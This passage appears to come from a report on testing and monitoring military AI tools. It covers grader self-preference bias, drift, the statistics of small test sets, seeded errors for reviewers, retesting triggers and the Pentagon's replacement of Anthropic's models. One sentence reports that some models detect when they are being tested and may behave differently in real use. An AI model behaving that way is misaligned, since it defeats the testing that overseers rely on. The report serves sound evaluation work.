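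Models can also be poor judges of their own work. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text as graders and found that every one favoured its own output, though the bias was fairly low in GPT-4o. Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce this preference and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). Using a different model from the same developer may not solve the problem, since research reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that graders favoured models from their own family even when following a detailed rubric.

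The size of the bias is less clear. Garg (2026) found in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* that models only slightly favoured stories from their own family. Some apparent favouritism may also be justified, because a model's own family may have produced the better answer. For intelligence summaries, shared blind spots are probably a bigger danger than favouritism. If a model left out the villager's remark because it seemed trivial, a grader built on the same model may not notice that it's missing.

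If people read only the summaries that the automated grader flags, they save time but miss some bad ones. Suppose that 28 of the week's 200 summaries are bad and that the grader performs as Llama did with the stricter prompt. It flags about 16 bad summaries and 44 good ones. Double grading those 60 takes people 12 hours, compared with 40 hours for all 200, but nobody reads the other 140, which include about 12 bad ones. If people also grade 20 of the 140, chosen at random, they work another four hours and find about two bad summaries on average, which is enough to show that the automated grader is missing some.

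## Tracking quality after fielding

A unit that carefully grades its AI summaries in March can't assume they will be as good in June. By then the supplier may have installed a new model, a clerk may have rewritten the prompt, a different drone may be sending the pictures, or the enemy may have found a new way to hide launchers. Each of these can cause drift, a change in output quality over time. The Department of Defense warns its test teams that drift can be gradual or sudden. A gradual decline is probably more dangerous because officers get used to it.

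### Four causes of drift

| What changed | Example from the launcher case | Check most likely to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A new version writes shorter summaries and drops the villager's remark | Rerun the same test cases with the same prompt |
| Prompts | A clerk adds "keep it to three sentences" | Save every version of the prompt and rerun the test cases after each edit |
| Data | A new drone sends darker, more compressed video | Compare the incoming pictures with last month's |
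| Situation | The enemy fits launchers with fake drilling masts | Grade a random sample of recent outputs against fresh evidence |

Rerunning old cases can't reveal a change in the data or the situation, because the test photographs stay the same. They are as clear as before and still show last year's launchers. Comparing new pictures with the old ones by brightness, resolution and angle gives a quick warning, because nobody has to identify the vehicles first. But darker pictures don't always lead to more errors, so someone still has to grade some outputs.

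The model and the prompt sometimes change at the same time. If the test score then falls from 45 out of 50 to 38, the unit can rerun the cases with the old prompt on the new model, then with the new prompt on the old model. If the first combination scores 44 and the second 39, the new prompt is the more likely cause of the drop.

Few established methods exist for monitoring AI after fielding. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held with federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. Participants complained that they had no trusted standards for monitoring AI in service, that drift was hard to detect, and that they did not know how often to check for it. They also asked how to monitor a system on a network cut off from the internet, as many classified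 networks are. The supplier can't monitor its model there, so the unit has to collect the evidence itself.

### A routine for a small team

*How to Keep Generative AI from Crashing in Combat* (Levinson, 2025) proposes a routine that a small Space Force team could run with a spreadsheet. Daniel Levinson ran language-software companies for many years before joining the Space Force as a lieutenant colonel in 2024.

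The team first appoints one member as its "quality assurance sentinel", who needs to know the subject well but doesn't need to understand algorithms. Over a few weeks, the sentinel, colleagues and supervisors agree on what a good output looks like for each use of the software. The criteria include factual accuracy, speed, the rate of invented content, relevance, clarity and tone.

The officer then collects 20–50 test cases for each use, runs them and records the scores. The team reruns the cases periodically and whenever anyone updates the model or a prompt. It can also use the cases to choose between two competing models. Every prompt goes into a store that keeps old versions, so the officer can see who changed what and roll back to an earlier version if quality drops. Each use has a red, amber or green status, which the officer explains at a weekly meeting. A log of past failures and odd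 behaviour helps whoever takes over the job.

The routine takes little time. At six minutes per output, an analyst on the team can grade 50 cases in five hours. That analyst is also more likely than a distant contractor to know local details, such as that farmers in the district use drilling rigs.

The main weakness of this arrangement is that the quality officer who grades the team's performance must also validate every output before the team uses it in a briefing or passes it on, and looks after the prompts as well. An officer who approved a bad summary on Monday has to grade the team's performance on Friday. Two teams could fix much of this with little extra work by having each quality officer grade the other team's outputs.

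Levinson reports no trial of the routine and relies on long commercial experience. An army could test the routine by randomly assigning some teams to adopt it and having outsiders grade every team's outputs without knowing which teams had adopted it. Levinson expects AI to take over the officer's job eventually, but the poor agreement between automated graders is a reason not to rush that change.

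### What 50 cases can show

Suppose the software gets 45 of 50 test cases right. Its measured accuracy is 90%, but a different 50 cases would probably have given a slightly different score. The 95% confidence interval, a standard measure of this uncertainty, runs from about 79% to 96%. With only 20 cases, near the bottom of Levinson's range, and 18 right, the interval runs from about 70% to 97%. A commander who needs at least 85% accuracy can't tell from either result whether the software is good enough.

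A small sample with no errors also doesn't show that the error rate is low. If software makes errors in 6% of its outputs, the chance that 50 outputs contain none is 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5%. Fifty outputs without an error are therefore consistent with an error rate of nearly 6%, which would mean almost 60 errors a week in a unit that handles 1,000 outputs a week.

Detecting a change takes more cases, because both the old and the new score are uncertain. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, and the unit grades a fresh set of cases in each period. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of cases it needs in each period is

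*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 × √(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2)]² ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 199.

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate, the 0.84 sets the chance of detection, and 0.85 is the average of the two accuracies. With 50 new cases in each period, the unit would detect the fall in accuracy less than a third of the time, even though the software's error rate had doubled.

### Why rerunning the same cases helps

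Levinson's team gives the same 50 cases, rather than fresh ones, to the old and new versions, so neither version gets an easier set. The evaluator can then count only the cases that one version got right and the other got wrong.

If the new version is neither better nor worse, each changed answer is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a fair coin toss. With six losses and no gains, all six changes went the same way, and the probability of that happening by chance is 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3%. This probability is called the *p*-value, and many researchers treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real change.

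| Right answers lost | Right answers gained | Score (was 45) | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 40 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0 | 39 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 1 | 40 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 1 | 38 | 0.04 |

A single gain among the losses makes the evidence much weaker, so the evaluator has to save the answer to every case. A total of 40 could come from five losses and no gains, or from six losses and one gain.

Language models can give different answers to the same question, as Rao and colleagues note. A unit can learn how often this happens by running the same version twice on its test cases. If three answers change between those runs, three changes after an update are little evidence that the update had an effect. A first score is also less reliable if the unit adjusted the prompt until the test cases came out well. The next run will probably score lower even if nothing has changed, because part of the first score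 was luck.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A team that checks five uses every week runs 260 tests a year, and a 5% threshold could produce up to 13 alerts when nothing has changed, some of them for apparent improvements. Levinson doesn't say what should turn a status amber or red. It would make sense to do more grading at amber and stop the tool at red.

Some failures should get a red status whatever the *p*-value. If the new version omits the drilling crew from a test summary that the old version got right, only one answer has changed, but that kind of error can kill people. The unit can decide in advance which cases like this every version must pass.

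### Why fixed tests age

A test set reflects the world as it was when the data was collected. In 2019 Levinson's company was monitoring Chinese social media when users began to discuss a "new SARS". They soon invented slang for the disease to get past the censors, and the company's models missed or misread some of it until an analyst stepped in. An old test set would have contained none of this slang, so the models could still have scored perfectly on it.

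Scores can also rise without the work improving. Each time the team adjusts a prompt to fix a failed test case, the prompt fits those 50 cases a little better but may do no better on new ones. The supplier's engineers can do the same if they see the cases. Rao and colleagues add that some models have been able to detect when they were being tested, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use.

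The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI, tells testers to withhold an independent test set from developers and let it become more comprehensive over time. New cases can come from recent failures, and the incident repository that senators have proposed could supply some from other units. But these cases are harder than average, so adding them lowers the score even if the software is as good as before. To keep scores comparable, a unit can leave 50 old cases unchanged and report results on the new ones separately.

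### Sampling live outputs

To learn how well the software works now, the evaluator has to grade a random sample of its current outputs. If officers instead send in the outputs that bothered them, the evaluator sees only the errors they noticed. If the software produces 1,000 outputs a week, a computer can pick 50 at random from all of them, including those that approvers refused, before anyone knows how the cases turned out.

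At 50 cases a week, the unit needs about four weeks to collect the 199 in the earlier calculation. If accuracy fell from 90% to 80% at the start of those four weeks, the software would produce 400 more wrong outputs than usual by the end of them.

The unit can respond sooner if it has first established the normal error rate from several hundred outputs, because only the current rate is then uncertain. At a normal error rate of 10%, a weekly sample of 50 outputs contains five errors on average, and ten or more in about 2.5% of weeks. If the unit treats ten or more errors as an alarm, it will have roughly one false alarm a year. If the error rate doubles to 20%, the alarm will go off in about 56% of weeks, giving the unit an 80% chance of noticing within two weeks. This simple rule would miss smaller changes, which would still take months of data to detect.

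Grading depends on reference answers, which Rao and colleagues describe as often late, costly or unavailable. In the meantime, a unit can watch figures that need no grading, such as the share of vehicles the software flags or the share of recommendations that officers refuse. If refusals jump from 15% to 25%, the unit needs graded cases to tell whether the software has become worse or a recent mistake has made the officers more cautious.

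The Federation of American Scientists notes that there is no agreed interval for retesting systems in service and wants the Pentagon to study the question. It seems more sensible to schedule tests by number of outputs than by number of days, because a headquarters that handles 1,000 targets a day can do as much harm between two monthly checks as a quieter one would do in years.

### Measuring reviewers with seeded errors

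The people who review the software's outputs also change over time. They get tired, learn its patterns, or come to trust it after it performs well for a month. None of the checks described so far measures this. An evaluator who studies only real outputs has to find the errors before counting how many the reviewers stopped.

Seeded errors solve that problem. The evaluator plants wrong outputs among the real ones, without telling reviewers which they are, and counts how many the reviewers catch. Airports test security screeners the same way, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage.

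If reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeded errors, the measured catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 67% to 89%, so they would miss between 11 and 33 of every 100 real errors. That is precise enough to show that the reviewers are useful, but not to rank them individually, because an officer who catches four of five seeded errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 38% to 96%. The evaluator also has to check how many good outputs the same reviewers reject, because people who know they are being tested may reject anything doubtful.

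The result applies to real errors only if the seeded errors resemble them. A picture of a tractor labelled "launcher" is too easy to spot. Confirmed mistakes from earlier months, with the date and place changed, work better. They should include misleading photographs as well as obvious blunders.

The number of seeded errors matters too, since people check more carefully when errors are common. In a week with 1,000 outputs and 100 real errors, 12 seeded ones raise the error rate only from 10% to about 11%, and the unit has nearly 50 results after four weeks. If the software makes only ten errors a week, the same 12 would more than double the rate and probably make reviewers look more alert than they normally are. The unit could seed one error a week instead, but it would need almost a year to collect 50 results.

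### Keeping seeded errors out of real decisions

A seeded error in a targeting queue is a false report of a target, and an officer who believes it may do more than press "approve". The officer might phone an artillery unit, divert a drone or warn a patrol. Several precautions reduce that risk:

- The system that passes approvals onward accepts only outputs on a list of genuine ones. If someone forgets to mark a seeded case, the system blocks it by default.
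- The screen identifies the case as a test as soon as the reviewer answers, and blocks messages and calls for supporting action about it until then.
- An officer outside the review team holds the list of seeded cases and can withdraw them at any moment, for instance when a real attack begins.
- The evaluator deletes each case from operational databases afterwards and confirms the deletion, so that no later summary cites it as a sighting.
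- Engineers test the block from end to end, with no weapon connected, before the first seeded case goes in.

These precautions are enough for a queue that people work through at a desk, but not for a weapon that can fire by itself. A false missile track contributed to the Patriot shootdown near Karbala in 2003, so nobody should plant one in a live system like that. Crews can face seeded errors in a simulator, but they will know it's an exercise and may be more alert than on a quiet night.

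### Triggers for retesting, suspension and legal review

A unit under pressure will be reluctant to switch off a tool it depends on, so it helps to decide beforehand what would justify doing so. For the launcher software, the conditions might be as follows.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| New model version, edited prompt, or new sensor or data feed | Rerun the test cases before use, then grade live outputs |
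| Ten or more errors in a week's 50 live outputs | Grade more outputs and look for the cause |
| Reviewers catch fewer than 30 of 50 seeded errors | Slow the flow of outputs or add reviewers |
| Failure of a case that every version must pass | Suspend the tool, then restore the last version that passed or work by hand |
| New kind of target, region or mission, or a step that no longer needs approval | Suspend the new use until lawyers and testers have reviewed it |

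Rolling back to an earlier version can undo a change to the model or the prompts, but it doesn't help when the situation itself has changed. If fake drilling masts start to appear, for example, the earlier version wasn't trained on them either, so the unit has to restrict the tool, retrain it or do without it.

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when anyone plans to modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. An approved autonomous weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those originally approved. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* urged the department to define how it would handle model retraining. The revised directive covers changed algorithms but doesn't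 specify how much retraining counts as a substantial difference.

The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing requires program managers to write down the criteria that will trigger new tests after fielding. It also requires testers to support timely detection of changes in the data, automatic alerts, and the ability to return to an earlier version. According to the department's guidebook, test teams that would normally shrink or close once a weapon is in service must stay in place for AI. Keeping those teams will be difficult while the Pentagon is cutting its operational test office.

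The manual expressly excludes generative AI until testing procedures mature, the guidebook leaves it to future editions, and the directive covers only weapons. A staff that uses a language model to summarise intelligence therefore gets little help from these documents and has to set its own triggers.

### A forced change of supplier

Rollback also works only if the old version is still available. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, the maker of Claude, a supply chain risk and barred it from contracts. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that the company would not relax its limits on using its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for "all lawful purposes".

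Claude was by then part of Maven and other classified systems. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), citing the BBC, reports that the Pentagon missed its end-of-August target for finishing the switch because Claude was in so many systems. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that about 90% of the work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). An appeals court upheld the ban later that month, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono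 deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

For an evaluator, a change like this is closer to a new system than to an update. A prompt that worked well with one model may work badly with another, so the prompts change too. Reviewers have learned where the old model tended to go wrong, and they may catch a smaller share of errors until they learn the new model's faults. If the unit also used the banned company's model as an automated grader, it loses that way of measuring quality at the same time.

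Changing suppliers can also change the limits on use. Toh and Mullins write that the Pentagon's deals with other companies appear to give it more control over how it uses their models. A restriction that existed only in the old supplier's contract won't carry over, so lawyers should check whether any military rule replaces it.

A unit with a few weeks' notice that its model will be replaced could run the old model on all its test cases and save the answers. It could then give the same cases to each candidate, run the best one alongside the old model on live work, and grade a larger random sample of outputs for the first month. Without notice, it could compare the new model only with whatever scores it had already saved for the old one.

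Public accounts of how the replacements performed rely on opinion. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the switch had not disrupted operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Both men had reasons to describe the change as a success. They may be right, but users can like a fast, fluent model even if it leaves out the drilling crew, and operations can continue smoothly while more errors get through. In late October, Toh and Mullins still thought it was unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement.

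Michael called it a mistake to have depended on one model, whoever made it. A second supplier protects a unit only if someone has already tested its model on the unit's own cases and keeps the scores up to date, which roughly doubles the grading work. The Pentagon's responsible-AI toolkit prompts buyers to think about this early. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* includes questions on whether a contract avoids dependence on one vendor, gives auditors access to the model, and budgets for continuous monitoring and retraining.

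### Monitoring on Maven and GenAI.mil

MSS Training Hub's *Concepts Guide TM40M ML Engineer*, a training guide on an unofficial website, appears to be for people who build models for Maven in US Army Europe and Africa. It tells them to install monitoring tools when they field a model, respond to drift alerts, and validate a retrained model again before it replaces the old one. It also forbids automated actions based on a model's prediction without human approval. It is unclear who wrote the guide, and it lists duties without giving any results, so it is weak evidence of what Maven engineers actually do.

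The evidence on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for using commercial language models in everyday work, is mostly personal impressions. One official told Vincent that staff must run a product through AI at least once before bringing it in. That may teach them to use the tool, but it leaves the office with no unassisted work for comparison. Another said that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. This is a complaint about missing features and doesn't show how often either tool was wrong.

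The Pentagon wanted better measurements. The testing harness Peck described could show that a new model does worse on standard missions. Someone would have to test the officers in one farming district to find out whether they still catch the model's mistakes there.
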